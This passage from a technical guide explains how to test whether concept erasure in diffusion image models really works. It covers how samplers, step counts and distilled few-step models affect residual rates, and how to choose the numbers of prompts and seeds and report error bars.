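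$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

It then puts back the amount of noise that belongs at the next step:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat{\epsilon} + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture with *t* steps to go, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the guided noise prediction, and $z_t$ is fresh random noise. The number $\alpha_t$ rises towards 1 as the picture gets cleaner. The amount of fresh noise depends on a parameter η, which usually lies between 0 and 1:

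$$\sigma_t = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}$$

(This η has nothing to do with the negative strength in ESD's training target, which has the same symbol.)

If α goes from 0.50 to 0.55 in one step, the remaining noise has a variance of 0.45, whatever the value of η. All of this variance comes from the network's predicted noise when η is 0, but about 18% of it comes from new noise when η is 1.

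DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) is an older sampler that always adds noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\;\hat{\epsilon}\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

DDPM and DDIM at η = 1 have identical equations if DDPM uses the same noise level. Their results should therefore be very similar, and agreement between them is weak evidence for anything beyond this equivalence.

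When η is 0, the last term of the DDIM update is zero, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness. The seed fixes that noise, so each combination of prompt and seed gives exactly one image, and a tester who wants 20 images from one prompt needs 20 seeds. When η is above 0, the sampler also adds random noise during denoising, so the same starting noise can lead to many different images. Most software draws this added noise from the same seed, so a tester who wants to see those other images has to keep the starting noise and change the seed only for the added noise.

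The project page for *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* explains that noise enters whenever σ is above 0. The paper's appendix mistakenly describes DDIM at 1 as "deterministic", but only DDIM at 0 is deterministic.

### A large effect with an uncertain cause

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* compares samplers on models from which ESD-u, ESD-x or UCE had erased one of 13 concepts: ten objects and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. These are the shares of images in which the detector found the concept:

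| Sampler | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, apparently DDIM at 0 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| DDIM at 1 | 13.8% | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| DDPM | 13.0% | 20.4% | 16.9% |
| Extra noise, best of 24 images | 27.7% | 30.7% | 21.9% |

An ordinary stochastic sampler appears to bring the erased concept back four to fourteen times as often as a deterministic one. If so, a tester who used only DDIM with eta set to 0 would badly underestimate how often users of other samplers might see the concept.

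The last row comes from a probe that adds more noise than either standard sampler. It combines six values of η from 1.0 to 1.85 with four small multipliers, giving 24 images per prompt. CLIP then picks the image closest to the target concept. This is a fair way to look for traces of a concept, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary image contains it.

The preprint doesn't state whether DDIM at 1 and DDPM also got several tries. If they did, the extra tries could explain the whole rise. With independent tries, the chance of at least one success in 24 is

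$$1-(1-p)^{24}$$

where *p* is the chance of success on one try. A rate of 1.0% would become 21%, and rates of 3.6% and 4.4% would become 59% and 66%. Real tries aren't independent, because some concepts return easily and others hardly ever, so the true gain would be smaller. But about 15 independent tries would be enough to explain the result for ESD-u, six for ESD-x and between four and five for UCE.

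The CLIP scores suggest that the ordinary samplers did get more than one try. The average score for ESD-u rises from 20.9 on standard prompts to 25.8 with DDIM at 1. The base model's own images average about 30, so an extra 13% of images with the concept should raise the average by only about one point. Picking the highest-scoring image from several would raise it much more, even when none of them shows the concept.

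The probe's 24 combinations also include η = 1 with a multiplier of 1, which is ordinary DDIM at η = 1. If that sampler produces the concept in 18.3% of UCE's images on a single try, it is surprising that 23 more tries, most of them with more noise, raise the rate only to 21.9%. One possible explanation is that a few concepts return almost every time and the rest almost never.

Neither detail is proof. The appendix excludes art styles from its classification results in one place but refers to all 13 concepts in another, so the rows may also cover different concepts. If the standard figure for ESD-u covered only the objects, a rate of about 56% on the three styles would produce the 13.8%. The sampler comparison also has no row for the base model, so a change in the base rate could explain part of the difference.

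The size of the effect can't be determined from theory alone. With a perfect network and very many steps, deterministic and stochastic sampling without guidance would produce the same range of images in the same proportions. Real samplers take a few dozen guided steps with an imperfect network, and editing that network may well make its predictions less consistent from step to step. Fresh noise could then move an image back to a state from which the network still generates the concept. The paper's proof sketch for this idea assumes that deterministic sampling never produces the concept, but it did so in 1.0% to 4.4% of images in the paper's own standard test.

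The paper's code is public, and rerunning it with one image per prompt and seed for every sampler, on both the base and erased models, would resolve most of these uncertainties. Until then, the comparison is a good reason to include a stochastic sampler in a test, but not a reliable estimate of how much the residual rate will rise.

### Fewer steps on the same model

The early steps strongly influence the final image. In another test from the same paper, the base model ran the first five of 50 steps and the erased model ran the rest. The concept appeared in 32.5% of ESD-u's images and 42.7% of UCE's. When the base model ran the first ten steps, the rates were 36.9% and 62.1%, compared with 78.0% for the base model alone. Much of UCE's suppression therefore seems to happen in the first fifth of the process. When a sampler uses fewer steps, each step covers more of the process and the erased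 model is applied fewer times.

Ziv and Sharif measured what happens when someone shortens generation without changing the model. They chose 16 steps as a lower setting that still gives coherent pictures, and used NudeNet on five images from each of 1,000 explicit prompts:

| Model and erasure method | Steps | Base rate | Residual rate | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ESD | 28 | 24.3% | 8.2% | 34% |
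| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ESD | 16 | 24.9% | 8.6% | 35% |
| FLUX Dev, EraseAnything | 50 | 25.6% | 8.2% | 32% |
| FLUX Dev, EraseAnything | 16 | 28.1% | 10.0% | 36% |

Cutting the steps from 50 to 16 raises all the rates, but not by much. The changes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large are small enough to be chance. On FLUX Dev, the erased model's rate rises by more than a fifth, and about half of that increase matches the rise in the base rate. Using fewer steps therefore makes the erasure somewhat less effective, but the effect is much smaller than the one reported for changing the sampler.

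Ziv and Sharif also tried more step counts with a single suggestive prompt, generating 200 images at each setting with the same seeds. They measured the images' CLIP similarity to the word "nudity". For FLUX Dev, the average rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at eight. Because the score is continuous, it can rise without any more images counting as nude.

The effect appeared for violence as well as nudity. On prompts about violence, the share of unsafe images from the unedited models rose from 62.3% to 64.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 54.6% to 55.5% for FLUX Dev, again at 16 steps.

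### Models made for a few steps

Switching to a few-step model causes a larger change. Developers make these models by distillation, training a fast "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher". Ziv and Sharif compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its student, Turbo, and FLUX Dev with its student, FLUX SCFM. The students used four steps and the teachers used 28 or 50.

Both students produce more nudity than their teachers before any erasure. The table gives residual rates after erasure, with relative residuals in brackets:

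| Method | 3.5 Large (teacher) | 3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base rate) | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% (34%) | 15.0% (47%) | 5.7% (22%) | 8.4% (26%) |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% (61%) | 29.9% (93%) | 8.2% (32%) | 16.3% (50%) |
| UCE | 18.5% (76%) | 22.5% (70%) | 21.1% (82%) | 27.8% (85%) |
| SPEED | 22.4% (92%) | 28.9% (90%) | 22.8% (89%) | 30.8% (94%) |

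Every method leaves more nudity in the student than in the teacher, and Ziv and Sharif conclude that erasure is markedly less effective on few-step models. The relative residuals support this for EraseAnything and, to a lesser extent, ESD, but not for UCE and SPEED, which remove about the same share of the nudity from students as from teachers. Those two methods leave more in the students mainly because the students produced more before erasure. Ziv and Sharif's other detector, the safety filter that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion, gives much the same pattern.

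The ranking of methods also changes between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo version. EraseAnything beats UCE on Large, but it removes almost nothing on Turbo, where UCE does better.

The split fits part of Ziv and Sharif's explanation. Built-in guidance distorts the direction that ESD and EraseAnything train against, while UCE and SPEED calculate their edits without it.

Ziv and Sharif also found that some students are more sensitive than their teachers to small changes in the weights. A small random change altered Turbo's predictions about 2.3 times as much as its teacher's, and FLUX Schnell's about 4.4 times as much as FLUX Dev's. This sensitivity could make training-based edits less stable. It doesn't explain the result for FLUX SCFM, which is hardly more sensitive than its teacher but still retains much more nudity after EraseAnything.

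Erasing a concept from a fast model is still possible. DICE, which Ziv and Sharif designed for few-step models, lowers Turbo's rate to 3.2%, a relative residual of 10%. But the safety filter flags 43.1% of the images generated after erasure, compared with 66.5% before, so the measured success depends heavily on the detector.

A developer can also erase the concept from the teacher and transfer the edit to the student as a set of add-on weights. Of the three approaches Ziv and Sharif tried with EraseAnything, this one came closest to the erased teacher's result without matching it. Whichever approach the developer uses, testing the erased teacher can't replace testing the student.

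### One step, four steps and thirty

The number of steps can matter even within the range a fast model was built for. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested erasure at one and four steps on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Its method, ConceptACP, retrains only the cross-attention block it finds to be most closely linked to the target concept. ConceptPrune removes individual neurons, and SAEUron suppresses the concept during generation without changing the weights.

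The target concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Xiahou and colleagues report success rates, converted here to residual rates and averaged over the four concepts:

| Method | Residual rate, 1 step | Residual rate, 4 steps | Relative residual, 1 step | Relative residual, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base rate) | 82.9% | 94.5% | – | – |
| ESD | 82.8% | 71.8% | 100% | 76% |
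| UCE | 58.5% | 68.3% | 71% | 72% |
| ConceptPrune | 61.2% | 55.0% | 74% | 58% |
| SAEUron | 56.3% | 77.1% | 68% | 82% |
| ConceptACP | 20.0% | 30.9% | 24% | 33% |

(The paper's printed average implies a one-step base rate of 82.2%, but its figures for the four concepts average 82.9%.)

SAEUron has the second-lowest residual rate at one step and the highest at four. UCE's residual rate rises with more steps, but its relative residual barely changes because the unedited model's rate rises too. Most of that rise comes from Van Gogh's style, which the unedited model shows in 42.3% of images at one step and 92.3% at four. Its nudity rate falls slightly, from 92.6% to 88.4%. Ziv and Sharif's finding that fewer steps produce more unsafe images therefore shouldn't be extended to art styles.

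ESD's improvement is partly an artefact. Xiahou and colleagues trained a separate ESD model for each step count, so the comparison is between two different edits. The one-step edit hardly changed the model's images. At four steps, most of the improvement comes from parachutes, which the detector missed in 82.8% of images. Xiahou and colleagues describe those images as dense, abstract and cartoonish, so the detector may have failed to recognise parachutes in damaged pictures.

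Xiahou and colleagues also ran their one-step ConceptACP edit for up to 30 steps and report that the concepts stayed suppressed. They suggest that this works because early steps establish the layout of the picture. The result is some evidence that users can't undo an erasure just by adding steps, but the residual rate can still rise. Between one step and four, the average rose from 20.0% to 30.9%, and the rate for Van Gogh's style rose from 4.1% to 37.5%.

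The same paper gives some independent support for the difference between students and teachers. All five methods leave less of the four concepts in ordinary SDXL at 30 steps than in SDXL-Turbo at four steps. ConceptACP's residual rate, for example, is 10.8% on SDXL. But the paper reports no base rate for SDXL, and some methods badly damaged that model's other images, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better erasure.

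### Three configurations to test

As with the guidance scale, the main result should come from the configuration that people will actually use, including the exact model.

Two further runs can show whether the result depends on these settings. One uses a stochastic sampler with the original number of steps, and the other uses the original sampler with a different number of steps. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the set might be:

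| Run | Sampler | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | DDIM at 0 | 50 |
| Stochastic check | DDIM at 1 | 50 |
| Step-count check | DDIM at 0 | 20 |

Changing one setting at a time makes any difference in results easier to interpret. It also avoids testing a stochastic sampler at a very low step count, where it tends to produce poor images that a detector may misclassify. A fourth run with DDPM would add little, since it nearly repeats DDIM with η = 1. If the product already uses a stochastic sampler, DDIM with η = 0 can serve as the comparison.

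For a few-step model, one and four steps are a sensible pair. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX don't use the DDIM equation. Ziv and Sharif ran them with the Euler sampler, which normally adds no fresh noise, so the stochastic check needs a version that does. In many programs, "Euler a" adds noise at each step and plain "Euler" doesn't.

Every configuration should get the same prompts and the same number of seeds, with one image for each prompt-seed pair. Testing three configurations on two models with 50 prompts and four seeds requires 1,200 images. A tester can also calculate whether the concept appears in any of several tries, as long as every configuration gets the same number of tries. With DDIM at η = 0, those tries need different starting seeds.

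## How many prompts and seeds a test needs

A tester who can generate 300 images per model could run ten prompts with 30 seeds each or 300 prompts with one seed each. For most claims about an erased model, the second test is far more precise, because images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The usual error formula doesn't account for this, so it gives the same precision for both tests.

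### Why more seeds can't replace more prompts

An image is a failure if it shows the target concept. Each prompt *i* has its own failure rate $r_i$, the share of its images that would be failures over unlimited seeds with all other settings fixed. A single image from this prompt is a failure with probability $r_i$, so its score (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) has variance $r_i(1-r_i)$, and the average score over *m* seeds has variance $r_i(1-r_i)/m$.

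The prompts are a sample too. Suppose the tester draws *n* of them at random from all the prompts that the claim is about, where the rates have mean μ and variance τ². The observed rate for a randomly drawn prompt then varies for two reasons: prompts differ, and the seeds give only an estimate for each one. These variances add up to τ² + *W*/*m*, where *W* is the average of $r_i(1-r_i)$ over prompts. The residual rate *R* averages *n* such observations, which divides the total by *n*:

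$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of prompts and repeated answers in place of seeds.

More seeds shrink only the second term. The first depends only on the number of prompts, so once *W*/*m* is well below τ², adding seeds hardly helps. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds in total.

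Suppose the mean rate is 10% and the standard deviation between prompts is 20 percentage points. This would happen if one prompt in five brought the concept back half the time and the others never did. Then τ² is 0.04. The total variance of a single yes-or-no outcome is always μ(1 − μ), here 0.09, which leaves 0.05 for *W*. These are the standard errors, in percentage points, for four ways of spending 300 images:

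| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Standard error | Usual binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The binomial formula, $\sqrt{R(1-R)/N}$ for *N* images, gives the correct standard error only in the last row, where every image comes from a different prompt. In the first row, the 300 images carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. With ten prompts, even unlimited seeds would lower the standard error only from 6.5 to 6.3.

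With the first design, there is also a 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 11%, that all ten random prompts come from the harmless four-fifths. The test would then find no failures in 300 images, even though the model's true failure rate is 10%.

The formula assumes that images from different prompts are independent. If every prompt uses the same short list of seeds, a starting noise that tends to produce the concept can raise the rate for all of them. Giving each prompt its own seeds avoids this, and the base model can still use the same prompt-seed pairs as the erased model. Fixing the seeds makes a result repeatable but no more accurate. The formula also leaves out the variation that would come from training the erased model again.

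### When a test does need many seeds

Some claims concern only the prompts in the test, as when an artist wants a particular template with their name to stop working. Differences between prompts then don't add to the standard error, and only more seeds reduce it. The same applies to an average over ten fixed templates. In the example above, that average has a standard error of 1.3 points with 30 seeds per template, but it doesn't measure how well the erasure works on other templates.

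Finding the worst prompt also takes many seeds, because the highest of many rough estimates is usually too high. Suppose each of 100 prompts produces the erased concept 10% of the time, and the tester uses five seeds per prompt. There is about a 58% chance that at least one prompt will produce the concept three or more times, in which case the tester would report a rate of at least 60% for a prompt whose true rate is 10%.

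A second stage solves this. The tester runs a few seeds on every prompt, then runs perhaps 50 new seeds on each of the prompts with the highest rates. Only the new images should count towards the reported rate. The first stage may easily miss a prompt that works 10% of the time, but that matters little if the question is whether any prompt is reliable, because a prompt that works 80% of the time will almost always get through.

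### How uncertain a small count is

If the detector finds the concept in 2 of 10 independent images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. That range is a 95% Wilson interval, which the Python library SciPy computes with `binomtest(2, 10).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`. The more familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −5% to 45%, so it includes impossible negative rates and leaves out some plausible high ones.

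The familiar interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on tens of thousands of simulated datasets with known true rates. With 100 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Wilson intervals performed well, as did a simple Bayesian method that takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + failures and 1 + non-failures. For 2 failures in 10 observations, the Bayesian method gives an interval of 6% to 52%.

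Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands.

These simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 1, but a good erasure has a failure rate near zero, which is a harder case. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 100 independent images finds no failures 37% of the time. The familiar interval then has zero width, which wrongly suggests that the test has proved the concept is gone.

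A better limit for a count of zero comes from asking which rates would make that count unlikely. With *N* independent images and a true rate *r*, the chance of no failures is $(1-r)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a test finds no failures in 300 independent images, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. With only 30 images, it could be nearly 10%. These are one-sided limits, so the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval is a little higher. They cover only the failures the detector reports, so the true rate may be higher still if the detector often misses the concept in distorted images.

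The rule requires independent samples, and 300 images from ten prompts are not independent. Applied to them, it would give an upper limit of 1%, even in the unlucky tests described above, where the true rate is 10%. Counting prompts instead of images is safer. If none of ten randomly chosen prompts produced a failure, up to 26% of all prompts might still be able to produce one.

### Resampling whole prompts

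When each prompt has several seeds, the bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval that accounts for the grouping of images by prompt. It imitates repeating the test by drawing new samples from the existing results. From a test with *n* prompts, the tester draws *n* prompts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each prompt's images. This gives one new residual rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the new rates form the interval.

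Suppose ten prompts have 30 seeds each, and two of the prompts produce 15 failures each while the other eight produce none. The residual rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%. Resampling whole prompts gives an interval from 0% to 25%, because a new draw may contain neither of the two bad prompts or as many as five copies of them. A Wilson interval that treats the 300 images as independent runs from 7% to 14%. Resampling individual images would give nearly the same interval, because it also ignores which prompt each image came from.

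The bootstrap can also provide an interval for the relative residual. For each prompt drawn into a new sample, the tester includes its images from both the base model and the erased model. Once the sample is complete, the tester recalculates both rates and divides the erased model's rate by the base model's.

Prompts can form groups of their own. A language model that writes ten prompts from one set of attributes will probably produce ten similar scenes, so the tester should resample the attribute sets. In Miller's example, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the standard error was about three times as large once the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

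With only ten prompts, even the prompt-level interval is too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from small samples contain the true value less often than they should, and that the usual correction for grouped data fails when there is little data. If no prompt produces a failure, every bootstrap resample has none either, so the interval contains only zero. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian model that estimates the variation between groups. This helps, but not as much as adding prompts.

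### Concepts vary too

Fuchi and Takagi's benchmark, EraseEval, uses only five images per prompt, so its average scores are coarse. For prompts that name the concept, an image scores zero if both automatic checks find the concept, and usually about 0.97 otherwise. The averages for each concept mostly fall in steps of about 0.097, such as 0.097, 0.194, 0.388 and 0.580, so each average probably covers ten images, perhaps from two prompts. One score, 0.239 for the method LocoEdit on cats, doesn't fit this pattern. The benchmark's public code should confirm or correct the estimate of ten images.

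Fuchi and Takagi acknowledge that five images per prompt is few. They chose this number because of the cost of the commercial models that judge the images, about $30 in total, and suggest that up to 100 images would make the scores more reliable. If each concept really has two prompts, the extra images would help very little. With the variances from the earlier example, going from five images to 100 per prompt lowers the standard error from 16 points to 14. Using 200 different prompts with one image each, for the same total of 200 images, would lower it to about 2.

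The scores also differ greatly between concepts. UCE scores 0.97 for cats and 0.19 for dogs. If the count of ten images per concept is right, the checks found a cat in none of the cat images and a dog in eight of the dog images. The Wilson intervals for these rates are 0% to 28% and 49% to 94%, so chance in the seeds probably doesn't explain the difference. But the animals themselves may not explain it either, because two prompts per concept are too few to tell a difficult concept from a difficult prompt. GPT-4o also chose the replacement concepts, so UCE may have had a better one for cats.

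Whatever the cause, someone who tested UCE only on cats would call it nearly perfect, and someone who tested it only on dogs would say that it barely works. A claim about a method therefore needs a sample of concepts as well as prompts, which adds a third term to the formula. With *C* concepts, *n* prompts for each and *m* seeds for each prompt, the variance of the overall rate is

$$\frac{\kappa^2}{C} + \frac{\tau^2}{Cn} + \frac{W}{Cnm}$$

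where κ² is the variance between concepts. No number of prompts or seeds can reduce the first term.

EraseEval's results on six objects show how large that term can be. UCE scores 0.835 on average, and SPM, another erasure method, scores 0.802. The two methods score almost the same on cats and on three easy objects (a fish called a tench, gas pumps and golf balls), but SPM does much better on dogs and UCE on frogs. The average difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.13 across the six objects, so the results can't show which method is better.

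Few papers on new methods use enough concepts to avoid this. Apart from UCE and MACE, the papers that Wei and colleagues reviewed typically test between seven and 20. Every concept needs its own edited model, but that is a weak reason to test so few with the faster methods. The five methods in the EMMA benchmark took between 30 and 3,000 seconds to erase one concept.

EMMA, by contrast, covers 79 objects but has only five long descriptions of each. With the example's variances, the standard error from prompts and seeds would be about 9 points for a single object's rate and about 1 point for the average over all 79. EMMA is therefore much better suited to comparing methods than to deciding whether a particular model still draws dogs.

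### The chance of a failure in several tries

A user who doesn't get the picture they want can generate another. If erasure fails with probability *r* on each image from a fixed prompt, it fails at least once in *k* tries with probability $1-(1-r)^k$. The same calculation applies to the 24 tries in the sampler comparison.

A low failure rate per image offers little protection against a user who keeps trying. If an erased concept appears in 5% of images, the chance of getting it at least once is 23% in five tries and 64% in 20.

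This formula applies to one prompt at a time. If prompts have different failure rates, inserting their mean rate overestimates the average chance of at least one failure. In the earlier example, one prompt in five fails half the time and the rest never fail, so the mean rate is 10%, which gives 41% for five tries. But the bad prompts fail at least once in five tries 97% of the time and the others never do, so the true average is 19%. The estimate is too high because failures are concentrated on some prompts, and repeat failures on the same prompt don't count again. The curve $1-(1-r)^k$ flattens as *r* rises, so its average across prompts is below its value at their mean rate.

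Ziv and Sharif measured this directly on their 1,000 explicit prompts, with a score they call NudeNet@5, the share of prompts that produce nudity in at least one of five images. The "predicted" column shows what inserting the mean rate would give:

| Model | Rate per image | Any of five, predicted | Any of five, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, unedited | 24.3% | 75% | 52.4% |
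| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ESD | 8.2% | 35% | 26.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, unedited | 32.3% | 86% | 58.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, DICE | 3.2% | 15% | 12.3% |
| FLUX Dev, unedited | 25.6% | 77% | 55.7% |
| FLUX Dev, EraseAnything | 8.2% | 35% | 25.5% |

The measured figure is lower than the prediction in every row, which confirms that prompts differ a great deal. If the prompts' rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the standard deviation between prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is roughly 26 points before erasure and 12 points after ESD. With a standard deviation of 12 points, a test with ten prompts and 30 seeds would have a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 1.6 from the binomial formula.

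Erasure looks weaker when a test gives each prompt five tries and counts the prompt as a failure if any try produces nudity. In Ziv and Sharif's tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ESD leaves 34% of the original nudity when they count images, but 51% when they count failing prompts. For DICE on the Turbo version, the figures are 10% and 21%. If these edits had completely stopped some prompts from producing nudity and left the rest unchanged, both measures would have fallen by about the same share. Many prompts must therefore still produce nudity after erasure, but less often.

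A score of this kind is meaningless without the number of tries. A tester with more than *k* images per prompt can calculate it without assuming anything about how the rates are distributed. If *x* of a prompt's *m* images are failures, the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes at least one is

$$1-\binom{m-x}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

The tester then averages this over the prompts. For a prompt with one failure in ten images, the estimated chance of at least one failure in five tries is 50%. The simpler formula would give 41% from the observed 10%. Its estimates are too low on average, because the curve's flattening also biases results based on a rough estimate of a single prompt's rate.

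### Choosing the numbers from a pilot run

A small first run can provide the variances, and the budget then determines the rest.

1. Decide what the claim covers. A claim about fixed templates needs only seeds, while a claim about how people ask for a concept needs a sample of prompts. A claim about an erasure method needs a sample of concepts as well.

2. Run a pilot on the erased model, with about 40 prompts and five seeds each. Several seeds are necessary because, as Miller notes, one answer per question can't separate the two kinds of variance. For each prompt, take the observed rate $\hat r_i$. Then calculate

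$$\hat W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat r_i(1-\hat r_i), \qquad \hat\tau^2 = S^2 - \frac{\hat W}{m}$$

   where $S^2$ is the sample variance of the observed rates. If the second result is negative, use zero. Suppose that 30 prompts produce no failures, four produce one, three produce two, two produce three, and one fails all five times. The residual rate is 10.5%, *W* is about 0.058 and τ² about 0.038, a standard deviation between prompts of 19 points.

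3. Work out what a prompt costs. If a large set of suitable prompts already exists, extra prompts are nearly free and one seed for each is best. New description prompts cost more, because somebody has to read them and the base model has to show that they work. For a fixed budget, the best number of seeds is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{seed}}}\cdot\frac{W}{\tau^2}}$$

   where the two costs are those of adding a prompt and of adding a seed to a prompt. Suppose that writing and screening a prompt costs as much as 12 images, and each seed costs two images, one per model. The formula gives three seeds.

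4. Divide the budget by the full cost of a prompt to get the number of prompts. With the pilot's variances and a budget worth 3,000 images, the options are:

| Seeds per prompt | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 166 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 136 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 93 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 41 | 3.1 |

One to ten seeds work reasonably well, so the exact costs hardly matter, but thirty is clearly too many here. If only 40 suitable prompts exist, as may be the case for a little-known painter, it makes sense to use them all and stop adding seeds once *W*/*m* is small compared with τ².

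5. Check whether the result would be precise enough. The number of prompts needed for a given standard error is (τ² + *W*/*m*) divided by the square of that error. With three seeds, a standard error of 1 point takes about 570 prompts. Halving the error always takes four times as many.

6. Allow for errors in the pilot. In the example, the prompt that failed all five times has a large effect: if it had produced no failures, the estimate of τ² would drop from 0.038 to 0.017. It is safer to plan for a larger variance than the pilot suggests. Fix the numbers before the main run, and don't add images until the result looks better.

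7. If the pilot finds no failures, its variances are zero and the formulas can't help. Use the 3/*N* rule instead, with one seed per prompt. To support a claim that the residual rate is below 1%, the main run needs about 300 independently chosen prompts without a single failure.

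## Reporting the result: error bars, comparisons and example images

Two papers may report the same residual rate of 10% even though one describa test that anyone could rerun and the other doesn't state the sampler, the guidance scale or a clear number of images. Readers can judge each result only by what the authors publish with it.

### Which settings papers publish

The table compares the main erasure tests in seven papers, five of them from 2025 and 2026. Results from six of the papers have already been discussed. The seventh, *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds a recent test on I2P. Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers each image away from one of several typical forms of a broad concept such as violence. The papers were chosen for convenience, so the table can't show how common any practice is in the field.

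| Paper | Prompts | Images | Sampler | Steps | Guidance scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | one photo template | 150 per class | DDIM | 50 | 7.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | one photo template | 200 per class | DDIM | 50 | not stated in the main text |
| *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, 2025 | 100, apparently per concept | one per prompt | DDIM at 0 | 50 | not stated |
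| Weng and colleagues, 2025 | five templates | 30 per template | DDIM | 50 | 7.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2026 | 4,703 from I2P; 50 character and 30 style templates | 10 per template | DDIM | 30 | 7.5 in most tests |
| Ziv and Sharif, 2026 | 1,000 explicit prompts | five per prompt | Euler | 4 to 50 | 3.5 on the slower models |
| Xiahou and colleagues, 2026 | 250 or 300 from a benchmark | five per prompt | not stated | 1 and 4 | not stated |

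Xiahou and colleagues mainly test SDXL-Turbo, where the missing guidance scale probably matters little because the model is normally run without guidance. But they also report results for ordinary SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the scale can matter a lot. Both papers marked "not stated" have public code, which may contain the values. Stating them in the paper is safer, because code can change after publication and its defaults may not be the settings used for the printed results.

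The number of images behind a result can be unclear even when a paper states it. Xiahou and colleagues list 300 prompts for churches and parachutes, with five images per prompt, or 1,500 images. But every success rate they report for these two concepts on SDXL-Turbo is a multiple of 0.4%, which fits 250 images and would be extremely unlikely with 1,500. Perhaps the 300 prompts cover six kinds of object, with 50 prompts and so 250 images for each. If so, a standard error calculated from 1,500 images would be about 2.4 times too small.

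On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with one image generated per prompt, the rates for churches and parachutes are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each rate comes from 50 images. ConceptACP's residual rate for parachutes is 2% and SAEUron's is 8%, which would be a difference of three images. Printing "4 of 50" beside "8%" would make the small counts obvious.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* describes "100 prompts spanning 13 concepts", which could mean 100 prompts in total or 100 for each concept. The percentages in its sampler comparison fit 1,300 images, which suggests 100 for each concept.

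### What an error bar covers

An error bar describes how much a result would move if somebody repeated part of the test. Lu and colleagues, Weng and colleagues and Xiahou and colleagues print their main erasure rates without one. Three other works do give a measure of spread:

| Work | Printed spread | What varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUB, unsafe content only | standard deviation over five repeats | seeds | new prompts, other concepts and probably a new erasure run |
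| *Six-CD* | bootstrap standard deviation | apparently images, and prompts with them | other concepts and a new erasure run |
| *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* | standard deviation "across runs" | not stated | impossible to tell |

HUB repeats its tests of nudity, violence and disturbing content five times with different seeds. The largest deviation, 2.6 percentage points, comes from a test with attack prompts. For the ordinary residual rate, no deviation exceeds 0.4 points, so new seeds would hardly change that rate.

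New prompts might change the result much more than new seeds do. HUB's residual rate is 34.4% for ESD and 34.0% for SLD, the method introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. The standard deviations over five repeats are 0.1 and 0.3 points, so the gap is nearly three times its standard error, and ESD probably does leave slightly more unsafe content on these particular prompts. But a new set of prompts from the same language model could easily reverse the order, and repeating the test with new seeds can't show whether it would.

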